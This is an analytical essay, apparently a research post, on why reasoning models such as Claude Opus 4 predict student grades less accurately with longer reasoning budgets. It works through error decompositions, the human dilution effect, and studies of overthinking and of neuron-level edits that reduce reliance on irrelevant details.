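In the trace from the smaller budget, Opus 4 goes through the features one by one. It describes the study time as significant and likely to help, then notes that 6.4 hours of sleep is less than the recommended seven to nine. It gives the most attention to the nine hours of physical activity. It checks that the hours add up to 24, suggests that the student might be an athlete, and concludes that exercise and lack of sleep will leave him exhausted. It first treats moderate stress as good for academic performance, but later lists it among the things that will harm performance.

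Opus 4 then predicts a grade that is "slightly above average but not excellent", which it turns into 6.7. The student is actually slightly below average, and the average is about 7.8. So Opus 4 ranked him too high but still gave him too low a grade, because it underestimated the average.

In the trace from the larger budget, Opus 4 makes most of the same points. It describes 6.2 hours as an above-average amount of study, though about three quarters of the students in the file study longer. It again describes physical activity as the main problem and stress at this level as manageable. But this time it predicts that the student will end up between 4 and 5, "well below their potential", and answers 5.

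Physical activity can't justify that answer. Each extra hour of it goes with a grade about 0.1 points lower, so a prediction based only on the nine hours of activity should be $7.78 - 0.101 \times (9.0 - 4.1) \approx 7.3$, the same as one based only on the study hours. Subtracting both penalties from the median counts the same missing study time twice and gives 6.8, close to the 6.7 from the smaller budget. But a grade of 5 is lower than any student's in the file.

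The example doesn't illustrate the effect of length well, because both printed traces are only about 300 words long. They appear to be complete, since Gema and colleagues mark cuts in other traces with dots and these have none. The gap between 6.7 and 5 could therefore come from chance differences between two runs, or from the larger budget in the prompt, rather than from extra reasoning. The example does show that Opus 4 can start from nearly the same observations and reach very different numbers.

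### Three sources of error

The fall from 7.2 to 5 could be part of a general drop in predictions or specific to students who exercise a lot. We can separate these two problems mathematically.

Let $\bar{\hat{y}}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average predicted and real grades, $s_p$ and $s_t$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMSE. The average of any set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so for the errors $\hat{y}_i - y_i$,

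$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{\hat{y}}-\bar{y})^2 + s_p^2 + s_t^2 - 2\,r\,s_p s_t.$$

The last three terms are the variance of a difference between two correlated variables. Adding and subtracting $r^2 s_t^2$ turns them into two parts that can't be negative:

$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar{\hat{y}}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{level}} + \underbrace{(s_p - r s_t)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(1-r^2)\,s_t^2}_{\text{association}}.$$

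The level part is zero when predictions are right on average. The spread part is zero when predictions vary only as much as their correlation with the real grades justifies. If a model can barely tell good students from weak ones, its predictions should stay close to the average, and the spread part grows when they don't. The association part depends only on the correlation between the predictions and the real grades.

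The four invented students from the first section, with real grades of 5, 7, 6 and 8, show how this works:

| Predictions | Level | Spread | Association | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow study: 6, 6, 7, 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow study, but two points lower: 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Follow sleep: 7, 6, 6, 7 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.22 |

The first two rows would look identical in a heatmap, but the second has a much larger error, even compared with predictions that follow the wrong feature.

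In the heatmap, the correlation $r$ between Opus 4's predicted grades and the real grades fell from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.14 at the longest budget. Real grades have a standard deviation of about 0.75, so if the predictions had had the ideal average and spread at both budgets, the RMSE would have risen only from 0.72 to 0.74. That increase is smaller than the 0.05 that Gema and colleagues require to count a change as inverse scaling.

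The spread of the predictions was probably not ideal, in which case a fall in correlation increases the error more. The RMSE would rise by about 0.05 if the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.3 at both budgets, and by about 0.10 if they varied as much as the real grades. The change in weights could therefore be enough to explain the result for Opus 4, but only if its predictions varied a fair amount.

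A general drop in the predictions could easily have a larger effect. If the predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.30 with the real grades, lowering all of them by half a point raises the RMSE from 0.72 to 0.88. But the effect depends on where the predictions start. If they were a quarter of a point too high on average, the same drop would leave them a quarter of a point too low, and the RMSE would not change.

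Gema and colleagues don't report the average prediction at each budget, so it isn't clear how much of the extra error comes from a general drop in the predictions. Adding two rows to each heatmap, for the average and the standard deviation of the predictions, would make this clear. The plots probably show the average absolute error, which the same three problems can also raise, but their contributions don't add up as neatly.

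The level matters particularly in zero-shot prompts, where the model has no example grades from which to estimate the average of 7.8. Always guessing 7.8 would give an average absolute error of about 0.6, assuming grades are roughly normally distributed. If the plots do show average absolute errors, any model with an error above that did worse than always guessing the average.

### Whether "spurious" is the right word

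Gema and colleagues describe a shift towards spurious correlations, which they also call "illusory correlations" in an appendix. Both terms suggest a false pattern in some data, but a zero-shot prompt contains no grades, so the model can't find such a pattern there.

The traces for student 471 suggest instead that reasoning changed how much weight Opus 4 gave to beliefs it already had. Both traces mention a recommended seven to nine hours of sleep, which is ordinary health advice and does not appear in the prompt, and both say that study time helps. Opus 4 presumably learned all of these beliefs in training.

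The beliefs about sleep and stress may well be true of real students. Karagozlu and colleagues cite studies that link balanced sleep and diet with higher GPAs, and others in which academic strain harms well-being and learning. They also cite research in which how students study matters more than how long they study. So even the prior that Gema and colleagues treat as reasonable, that study hours matter most, may be less reliable outside this dataset.

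This research supports the direction of the effects Opus 4 assigned to sleep and stress, but not the weight it gave them. The review doesn't compare the effect of an hour of sleep with that of an hour of study, and it doesn't imply that a student who sleeps 6.4 hours and exercises a lot should get a 5.

Relying on each of the three features also causes error for a different reason. Sleep has no relationship with grades in this file, though it is plausible that sleep helps in general. The "stress" label mostly identifies students who study a lot, though it is also plausible that stress does harm. Physical activity is associated with lower grades in the file, and Opus 4's mistake was to penalise it on top of the study hours. All three are spurious in the sense that relying on them does not help predict these grades.

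If sleep strongly affected grades in another group of students, the same shift in weights could improve predictions. Whether longer reasoning looks harmful therefore depends partly on the dataset. *Sleep Duration VS GPA for Freshmen* (2025) describes a more suitable one, covering 634 students at Carnegie Mellon, Notre Dame and the University of Washington, with sleep measured by Fitbit trackers and GPAs from the university registrar. Researchers could use these records to test whether giving more weight to sleep still worsens predictions when both sleep and grades are real measurements.

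## Whether longer reasoning causes the shift

Several models made worse grade predictions when their traces were longer, but that alone doesn't show that the extra length did the damage. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Length itself does harm. Every further step is another chance to bring in sleep or stress, and whatever the model writes then influences the rest of the trace.
- The order to use every token does harm. A model that has run out of useful things to write has to keep going, and may fill the space with weaker considerations.
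- Confusion causes both length and error. A run that goes wrong early may take longer to finish, so the long traces include more of the bad runs.
- Longer traces make answers more scattered. The model becomes less consistent about each student, but its average prediction for that student doesn't move.

More than one of these can be true at once. They predict different results:

| Explanation | Error at larger assigned budgets | Error in the longest of five runs, with no budget mentioned | Error of the average of many predictions per student, at larger assigned budgets |
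|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Order to use every token | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Confusion | No change | Rises | No change |
| Scatter | Rises | Rises | No change |

### Budgets that the researchers assign

In the controlled setup, every budget covers the same students, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Confusion can't explain it either, because Gema and colleagues grouped predictions by requested budget, not by the length of each trace. A confused run may be very long, but it stays in the group for its requested budget. Confusion could only raise the error at larger budgets if larger budgets made confusion more common, and then the budget would still be the cause.

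This comparison measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, which is the same as the effect of length only if the request changes the answer in no other way. In a hypothetical example, the average error is 0.70 with traces of 500 tokens and 0.78 with traces of 2,500. Dividing the difference by the extra length gives 0.04 points per thousand tokens. If half of the difference came from the wording of the prompt, the effect of length would be 0.02 points per thousand tokens.

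The wording of the instruction may well matter here, because few users tell a model to use up all its tokens. The instruction is the same at every budget from 1,024 tokens upwards, but following it requires more text as the budget grows. A model that would normally stop after 800 tokens already comes close to using a budget of 1,024, but to use a budget of 16,384 it has to write another 15,000 tokens about the same seven facts.

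The trend was weaker without the instruction to reason longer. Opus 4 and R1 got clearly worse in the controlled setup but not in the natural one. This would be expected if the instruction causes some of the decline, but other differences between the setups could also hide a real effect of length.

The cautioned setup seems to offer a better comparison because it keeps the reasoning budgets but drops the order to use them. Gema and colleagues report that predictions by Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 deteriorated less with this wording, while OpenAI's models behaved much as they had in the controlled setup. But the cautioned budgets leave out the step from no reasoning to some reasoning, where most of Opus 4's shift took place, so the softer wording may look more helpful than it was. It may also have shortened the traces, in which case the improvement could come from their length. Comparing predictions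 under the two wordings at the same actual trace length would be more informative.

### Runs ranked by length

The natural setup avoids the ordering problem, and ranking each student's five answers by length controls for differences in difficulty. This ranking doesn't control for differences between runs, so confusion is still a possible explanation.

A hypothetical model shows how large this problem can be. In an ordinary run, it writes 500 tokens and misses the grade by 0.5 points. In one run in five, it gets confused, writes 1,500 tokens and misses by 1.5. The chance that at least one of five runs is confused is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$, and the longest run is then always a confused one. The average error of the longest runs is therefore about $0.5 + 0.67 \times 1 = 1.17$. The shortest run is confused only if all five are, which almost never happens, so its average error is about 0.5.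 On the plot, the error would more than double with length, even though making an ordinary run longer would do no harm. With assigned budgets, one run in five would be confused at every budget, and the average error would stay at 0.7.

Something like this may have happened when Gema and colleagues tested the models on logic puzzles. All three Claude models and o3-mini solved more puzzles when given larger reasoning budgets, but when the researchers ranked natural runs by length, all nine models did worse in their longer runs. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one hypothesis after another and revisited deductions they had already made. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that models overthink more when they choose their own reasoning length. But a model that makes a mistake early in a puzzle will run into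 contradictions and need more text to deal with them. Such confusion would explain why longer runs did worse even though larger budgets helped.

The grades results differ in that the evidence of harm is stronger with assigned budgets than with ranked runs, so confusion can't be the main explanation. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse in both setups, and longer reasoning would explain both results for these models. It's also possible that the request for more reasoning did the harm with assigned budgets while confusion produced the trend in ranked runs, but that explanation needs two separate causes.

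For Opus 4, the evidence is mostly about whether the model reasons at all, and even that comparison also involves a change of instructions.

### Systematic error and scatter

A model can miss a grade because its predictions are consistently off in one direction, which is systematic error, or because they vary from run to run, which is scatter. Suppose that a student's real grade is 7, and that two models each predict it five times:

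| | Five predictions | Average size of the error | RMSE | Average prediction | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 7 | 0 |
| Shifted | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1.2 | 1.41 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

Both models miss by two points twice and by one point twice, and are correct once, so any measure based only on the size of individual errors is the same for both. Averaging the five predictions removes the scattered model's error, but the shifted model's average is still 1.2 points too low.

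The general rule is the bias–variance decomposition. If $\hat{y}$ is the prediction in a random run, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs, and $y$ is the real grade, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-y)^2\right] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-y)^2}_{\text{systematic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}-\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}])^2\right]}_{\text{scatter}}.$$

The systematic part is 0 for the scattered model and 1.44 for the shifted model, and the scatter is 2 and 0.56, respectively. Averaging $k$ independent predictions divides the scatter by $k$ but does not change the systematic part. This decomposition applies to repeated predictions for one student, unlike the earlier one into level, spread and association, which compares predictions across students.

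Scatter would also leave a recognisable mark on the heatmaps. Suppose that a model's average predictions for the students have a standard deviation of $s$, and that each run adds random noise with variance $v$. The noise is unrelated to every feature, so it multiplies all the correlations by the same factor:

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+v}}.$$

This factor is below 1, so adding noise moves every correlation towards zero.

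The correlation between Opus 4's predictions and study hours fell by about half from no reasoning to the largest reasoning budget. If extra scatter in the predictions had caused this, their correlations with sleep and physical activity would have halved too, but both became stronger. Scatter may have contributed to Opus 4's error, but it can't have produced the shift from study hours to sleep. The argument is weaker for o3 and R1, because the correlation between their predictions and the real grades moved up and down as the budget grew.

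Gema and colleagues could test this directly with the data they already have, because they ran each prompt three times at every budget. For two independent runs $a$ and $b$ on the same student,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}_a-y)(\hat{y}_b-y)\right] = (\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-y)^2.$$

Multiplying the errors of two runs for each student and averaging over all students therefore estimates only the systematic part of the error. Some of that part is unavoidable because the records don't fully determine the grades. But the students are the same at every budget, so a clear rise in the estimate would mean that the models' average predictions had got worse.

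### Studies that measured scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split errors into systematic error and scatter on several tasks, though not on the grades task. The study shares some researchers and three models (Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) with the grades experiment. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they collected 30 answers to each question from each model, then divided each question's answers into those with shorter and longer reasoning than the median for that question.

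Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but scatter made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half. If total error was about the same, the systematic part was smaller. The longer runs were less consistent but did not drift further towards particular wrong answers.

Hägele and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget. Larger budgets improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of scatter. So answers were more scattered when a run happened to be long, but generally not when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. This suggests that length itself did not cause most of the scatter, and that the model was often struggling in unusually long runs.

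An experiment with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question confirmed the effect of averaging. Averaging the probabilities from several answers reduced the scatter in proportion to the number of answers but left the systematic error unchanged.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found a stronger link between length and scatter by using budget forcing to extend traces with the word "Wait". They tested three small open-weight models trained on R1 outputs, and only on maths. A 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 82.2% of a set of school-level word problems with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000.

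Every trace received the same treatment, so confusion can't explain the fall. But repeatedly telling a model to wait is at least as unnatural as ordering it to use up a budget. When Gema and colleagues requested longer reasoning from Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the same set of problems, they saw hardly any change, but the traces stayed below 1,000 tokens. This is compatible with the decline that Ghosal and colleagues found at greater lengths.

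Ghosal and colleagues attribute the decline to scatter. As a measure they used entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary more:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. For the same small model on the word problems, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal traces to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens.

These entropies seem too high to reflect only different answers. On a harder set of maths problems, the model had an entropy of 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens while still getting 78.3% of its answers right. Even with base-2 logarithms, which need the fewest different answers to reach 3.0, that would take about 1,300 equally likely wrong answers per problem. The measure probably also includes differences in how the model words the same answer, so the real increase in scatter is likely smaller.

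Ghosal and colleagues also had the small model split 16,000 tokens across several separate traces and took the most common answer. On the word problems, this scored about 10 percentage points higher than a single normal trace, while one trace extended to 16,000 tokens scored about 12 points lower. The gain from voting shows that the model's normal answers vary enough for combining them to help, but not that this variation caused the decline in the extended traces. Testing that would require voting over many extended traces to see whether accuracy recovers.

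### Cutting a trace at several points

A more direct method is to cut a finished trace at several points and make the model answer at each cut. These answers are compared within the same trace, so neither the difficulty of the question nor differences between runs can explain a change.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used this method on five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They cut each trace at its line breaks and added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of a final answer. They also made the models answer with no reasoning at all. They call it harmful overthinking when a model is right at one of the cuts, or without reasoning, but wrong at the end. Here are some of their results, as percentages of all questions:

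| Model and benchmark | Right without reasoning | Right after the full trace | Right at some point but wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka, VMCBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 9.6 |
| ThinkLite-VL, VMCBench | 75.7 | 75.1 | 9.2 |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 13.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MathVerse | 38.6 | 48.2 | 11.3 |

The last column counts only the losses. The net effect of reasoning is the difference between the first two columns, which was close to zero in the first three rows and clearly positive in the fourth. For VL-Rethinker on MMStar, the full trace raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. At most 13.7% of questions went from right without reasoning to wrong at the end, and slightly more went from wrong to right.

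The last column also grows with the number of cuts, even if a model is only guessing. Suppose that a model picks one of four options at random at each of five points, the last of which is its final answer. It is always right a quarter of the time, so reasoning does it neither good nor harm. Yet the chance that it is right at one of the first four points and wrong at the last is

$$(1 - 0.75^4) \times 0.75 \approx 51\%.$$

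Caldarella and colleagues argue that random changes can't be the main cause. Harmful overthinking affected 24% of questions with free-form answers and only 11% of multiple-choice questions, even though free-form answers are much harder to get right by luck. This is a good argument against pure guessing, but it doesn't rule out that a model wavers between two plausible answers, and the free-form questions may also have been harder. The researchers found the same pattern in two models on text-only maths and science questions, so it is not limited to questions with images.

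To judge whether longer reasoning helps or harms, we need to count answers that change in either direction. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, call a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. They set the temperature to zero and forced models to answer at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. Without random sampling, a longer run should repeat the shorter one and then continue. The definitions are useful, but the published counts can't be right, because they imply a net gain of 111 correct answers on a set of 60 problems.

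Even with correct counts, this method has limits. The sentence that forces an answer is an unusual instruction. The model might also have written a different trace if the prompt had said that it would have to stop early. And a single trace shows only one way the reasoning could have continued.

### What cut traces would show about grades

A predicted grade is rarely exactly right, so the grades task would need a different definition of a flip. Researchers could count a negative flip when the error grows by more than, say, a quarter of a point between two cuts, and a positive flip when it shrinks by more than that. They should choose the cuts in advance, for example every 200 tokens. If they picked the best cut for each student afterwards, stopping early would look helpful even if the predictions only varied at random.

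Researchers could also calculate how strongly the predictions correlate with study hours, sleep and stress at each cut. If longer reasoning causes the shift, the correlation with study hours should fall and the correlation with sleep should rise with each later cut, including in traces from the natural setup. If the instruction to use every token matters, traces written under it should lead to worse predictions than natural traces cut at the same length. If confusion is the cause, the traces that end up longest should already give worse predictions at the early cuts.

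To test for scatter, researchers could let the model continue several times from the same cut. If further reasoning only adds scatter, the final predictions will vary, but their average will stay close to the prediction at the cut. If it adds systematic error, the average will move away from the real grade.

Cutting the traces short would also help explain why the two traces for student 471 make nearly the same observations but end in very different predictions. Researchers could ask for a grade after each of the remarks on study time, sleep and physical activity. If the grades for the two traces were similar at all these points, the gap would have to come from the closing paragraphs, where Opus 4 turns its observations into a number.

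R1 and Qwen3-32B would be good models to start with. Their weights are open, so researchers can stop and restart their traces freely, and their results in the controlled setup went in opposite directions.

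## How step-by-step reasoning gives weight to irrelevant details

In the traces that Gema and colleagues print for student 471, Opus 4 comments on each feature in turn before it gives a grade. This suggests a simple mechanism for the shift from study hours towards sleep and other features:

1. The model lists every feature in the record, whether or not it helps to predict grades.
2. It attaches a plausible story to each feature, for example that too little sleep harms concentration.
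3. Each story moves the predicted grade up or down.
4. Everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on the stories already in the trace, so an early remark about tiredness can make later ones more likely.

A list also gives the features more equal prominence. Study hours and sleep each get a line, although study hours are far more informative about grades. A model that answers immediately doesn't write the list, so the features it associates most strongly with grades may have more influence.

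The traces show the first two steps directly, but the third is an inference. Opus 4 never writes that it is subtracting 0.4 points for lack of sleep. It lists favourable and unfavourable comments and then gives a number, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determined it. It also doesn't give weight to everything it lists, since it writes that gender should make no real difference. The fourth step follows from how language models generate text, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is here, though the shorter trace for student 471 mentions his lack of sleep five times.

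If this mechanism is right, most of the change should come early, because a few hundred tokens are enough to comment on seven features. That fits Opus 4, whose correlations had mostly shifted by the 1,024-token budget. It fits o3-mini less well, because its predictions kept getting worse as its traces grew. The mechanism could explain this only if o3-mini kept returning to the same features and readjusting its prediction.

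Models may list everything because they treat the whole prompt as relevant. In their counting tasks, Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use all the information they were given. They point out that this may be desirable, and on most questions it probably is. But a prompt that supplies seven facts and asks for a number doesn't indicate that six of them are almost useless.

### What useless adjustments cost

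Take an invented student whose real grade is 8.2. The model starts from an average of 7.8 and adjusts for one informative feature and four uninformative ones, by 0.4 points each time:

| Feature | Story | Adjustment | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Works longer than most | +0.4 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Sleep | Probably tired | −0.4 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Social life | Easily distracted | −0.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
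| Extracurricular activities | Few other commitments | +0.4 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Stress | Finds it hard to concentrate | −0.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 |

The fourth adjustment happens to cancel out an earlier one. Across many students, such luck doesn't prevent the error from growing. Suppose that a prediction based on study hours alone has an RMSE of $\sigma$, and that the model then makes $k$ adjustments unrelated to the remaining error. If each has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then

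$$\text{RMSE}_k = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + k\,s^2 + k(k-1)\,\rho\,s^2 + k^2m^2}.$$

The term $k\,s^2$ is the cost of independent adjustments. The term with $\rho$ is the cost of stories that reinforce each other, and $k^2m^2$ is the cost of adjustments that tend to go in one direction. The following table uses $\sigma = 0.5$, roughly the error of a straight line based on study hours in the grades data:

| Useless adjustments | Up or down by 0.4, independently | Up or down by 0.4, with a correlation of 0.5 | Down by 0.4 for half of the students, otherwise none |
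|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 1.02 |

Adjustments that only lower the grade add the least error at first, because each one applies to only half of the students. At the fourth step, they start to add more error than the independent adjustments, because the penalties accumulate and pull down the average prediction. The middle column shows the effect of making each story part of the input for the next. If a remark about tiredness makes the model more likely to interpret the student's social life and stress as further signs of exhaustion, the adjustments stop cancelling out.

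The size of the adjustments matters more than their number. Four independent adjustments of 0.1 points raise the RMSE only from 0.50 to 0.54. A model could therefore comment on every feature without losing much accuracy, provided it kept its adjustments for uninformative features close to zero.

### The dilution effect in people

Psychologists found a similar problem in people, using a very similar task. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict a student's grade point average from how long the student studied. According to Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people made confident predictions when they knew only that the student studied for 3 or 31 hours a week. They moderated those predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

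Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people give more weight to irrelevant details when they have to justify their judgement. They gave 160 undergraduates a description of a student called Robert. Some read only how many hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Others also read, for example, that his friends considered him honest, that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each irrelevant detail useless for predicting grades.

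Half of the participants expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information, while the researchers promised the others complete confidentiality. Everyone had five minutes to think and write down their thoughts before predicting Robert's grade average. The researchers told them to answer 3.0, roughly the university average, if they found nothing useful. These are the average distances between their predictions and 3.0:

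| | Study hours only | With irrelevant details | With details supporting the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Expected an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant details reduced the effect of study hours on people's predictions to about 55% of its original size among those who did not expect an interview, and to 18% among those who did. Those who expected one also made slightly more extreme predictions when every detail pointed the same way, so caution alone does not explain the difference. They seem to have used more of the information without getting better at judging which parts were useful.

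Their written thoughts support this. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial, and a third thought that someone who played sport must have the energy to do well. These comments closely resemble what Opus 4 writes about sleep and exercise.

Among participants who had read the irrelevant details, those who wrote more complex thoughts made less extreme predictions, with a correlation of −0.46. But expecting an interview still increased dilution when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, so complex thinking explains at most part of the effect.

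### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The experiment varied the pressure to justify an answer, not the time people spent thinking, so it is closer to ordering a model to use all its tokens than to letting it run longer. Dilution experiments also compare judgements with and without the irrelevant details, but Gema and colleagues included all the features at every reasoning budget and varied only how much the model reasoned about them. To test for dilution directly, researchers could give a model only the study hours in one prompt and the full record in another, then repeat both at several budgets.

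**Dilution produces a different kind of error.** People who read irrelevant details moved their predictions towards the average both when Robert studied a lot and when he studied little, so they must have given less weight to study hours. If they had only added the same positive and negative stories to both predictions, the gap between them would have stayed the same.

In the grades data, this kind of moderation would do limited harm. If a model used the correct straight line for study hours but shrank its predictions towards the average as much as the participants did, its RMSE would rise from 0.51 to about 0.57 without an interview and 0.68 with one. Ignoring study hours completely would raise it only to 0.75. The error from useless adjustments has no such limit, and they can move a prediction far from the average, as with the grade of 5 for student 471.

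Opus 4's results can't come from moderation alone. Pulling every prediction towards the average by the same proportion leaves all correlations with the features unchanged, but Opus 4's predictions became more correlated with sleep. Opus 4 may also have given less credit for each hour of study, but we can't tell this from the correlations, which don't measure how many grade points each feature was worth.

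Researchers also disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the norms of conversation, which lead people to assume that others tell them things for a reason. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other people, so they may likewise treat sleep and stress as relevant because the question mentions them.

Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details matter because they change how well a person fits a category. A detail that doesn't suit the image of a hard-working student weakens the prediction of good grades, while a typical detail can strengthen it. This might explain why Opus 4 gave so much weight to nine hours of daily exercise, which hardly fits the usual image of a student.

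*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether irrelevant details cause the error. In its experiment with simple perceptual stimuli, people judged mixed evidence accurately but overestimated the informative evidence when they saw it alone. On this view, irrelevant details correct that overestimate. This can't fully explain Opus 4's results, because the correlation between its predictions and the real grades fell when it reasoned.

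### Giving reasons and adding up features

Wilson and Schooler (1991) studied the effect of reasoning more directly. They asked students to rate strawberry jams, and had some of them first analyse why they liked or disliked each one. The students who analysed their reasons gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who only tasted and rated the jams. As with Opus 4, everyone had the same options and only the reasoning differed. Unlike a student's grade, though, a jam rating is a preference and has no correct value.

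Considering several features can work well. Dawes (1979) showed that simply adding up relevant variables with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts do. This method works if someone has chosen sensible variables and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

In the grades data, a rule's accuracy depends heavily on which features it treats as good or bad. Suppose a rule puts study, sleep, physical activity and stress on the same scale and weights them equally. If it treats study and sleep as good and activity and stress as bad, as Opus 4 tended to do, Du's correlations imply that its predictions would correlate with real grades at about 0.24. Treating stress as good instead raises this to about 0.60, because the stress label in this file mostly identifies students who study a lot. Study hours alone do better than either version, at 0.73. Even the version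 that treats stress as bad does better than Opus 4 did at its longest reasoning budget, where the correlation was 0.14.

### Finding the effect inside a network

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, looked for the parts of five open-weight reasoning models that respond to irrelevant details, and then altered those parts. Traces and predictions can't show which parts these are. They used maths problems, where it is easy to add a statement without changing the correct answer. For example, a problem about the price of six notebooks might mention that two have blue covers.

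The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini write the altered problems. For each model, they collected 20 pairs in which the model solved the original problem but failed the altered one.

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other tokens, while units called MLP neurons add the results of calculations on the current token. If an irrelevant statement tends to change these numbers in a consistent way, that change defines a direction in the space of possible values. Fu and colleagues extracted two such directions.

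For the **token-level direction**, they fed the same finished trace to the model twice, once after the original problem and once after the altered one. Since the trace is identical, any difference must come from the added statement. They then selected the positions $S$ at which the statement most changed the model's probabilities for the next token, and averaged the differences:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\left[h(x^{\text{alt}}, y_{<t}) - h(x^{\text{orig}}, y_{<t})\right].$$

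Here $h$ is the residual stream at a given layer, $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is the trace before position $t$. They did this for the traces from both the original and altered problems, then combined the results across the 20 pairs, giving less weight to numbers that varied a lot between pairs.

For the **sequence-level direction**, they let the model write a separate trace for each version, averaged the residual stream over each whole trace, and subtracted one average from the other. This captures broader changes in how the model reasons but is less specific. The model got every altered problem in these pairs wrong, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between successful and unsuccessful reasoning, whatever caused the failure.

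Next, the researchers ranked neurons and attention heads by how much they contributed to each direction. They edited the top 25% of the neurons that contributed positively to the token-level direction, and all the attention heads that contributed positively to the sequence-level one. If $W$ holds a unit's output weights and $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited weights are

$$W' = (I - d\,d^\top)\,W.$$

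This removes the part of the unit's output that lies along $d$ and keeps the rest. For example, suppose $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a neuron adds $(2, 1)$. The part along $d$ has length $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the edit subtracts $2d = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The edit is permanent and requires no further training.

### Accuracy before and after the edit

Fu and colleagues tested the edited models on five sets of maths problems that did not include the pairs they had used to find the directions. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

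| Model | Original problems, before | Original problems, after | Altered problems, before | Altered problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 51.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.1 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4 | 78.1 | 66.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7 | 74.0 | 65.6 | 73.0 |
| Average | 65.2 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 65.5 |

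On average, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points on altered problems and by 2 points on the original problems. The gap between the two accuracies, as a percentage of accuracy on the original problems, fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. Every model improved on altered problems, but Qwen3-4B lost 2.7 points on the originals.

The edit may sometimes suppress useful information too, because neurons that help a model use irrelevant conditions may also help it use necessary ones. When Fu and colleagues edited only the neurons for the token-level direction, accuracy on the original problems fell for three of the five models.

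### Over-integration and overthinking

Fu and colleagues describe two patterns in the faulty reasoning. In over-integration, a model works irrelevant conditions into its solution. In overthinking, it repeatedly rechecks, revises or abandons sound steps.

They link over-integration to the token-level direction. One way to interpret a direction is to see which words it makes more likely. For this direction, those words included "also", "additionally", "given" and "mention", which a model might use to bring in another fact. For two models, the top words also included "unrelated" or its Chinese equivalent, so the direction may partly reflect the model identifying a statement as irrelevant, as well as using it.

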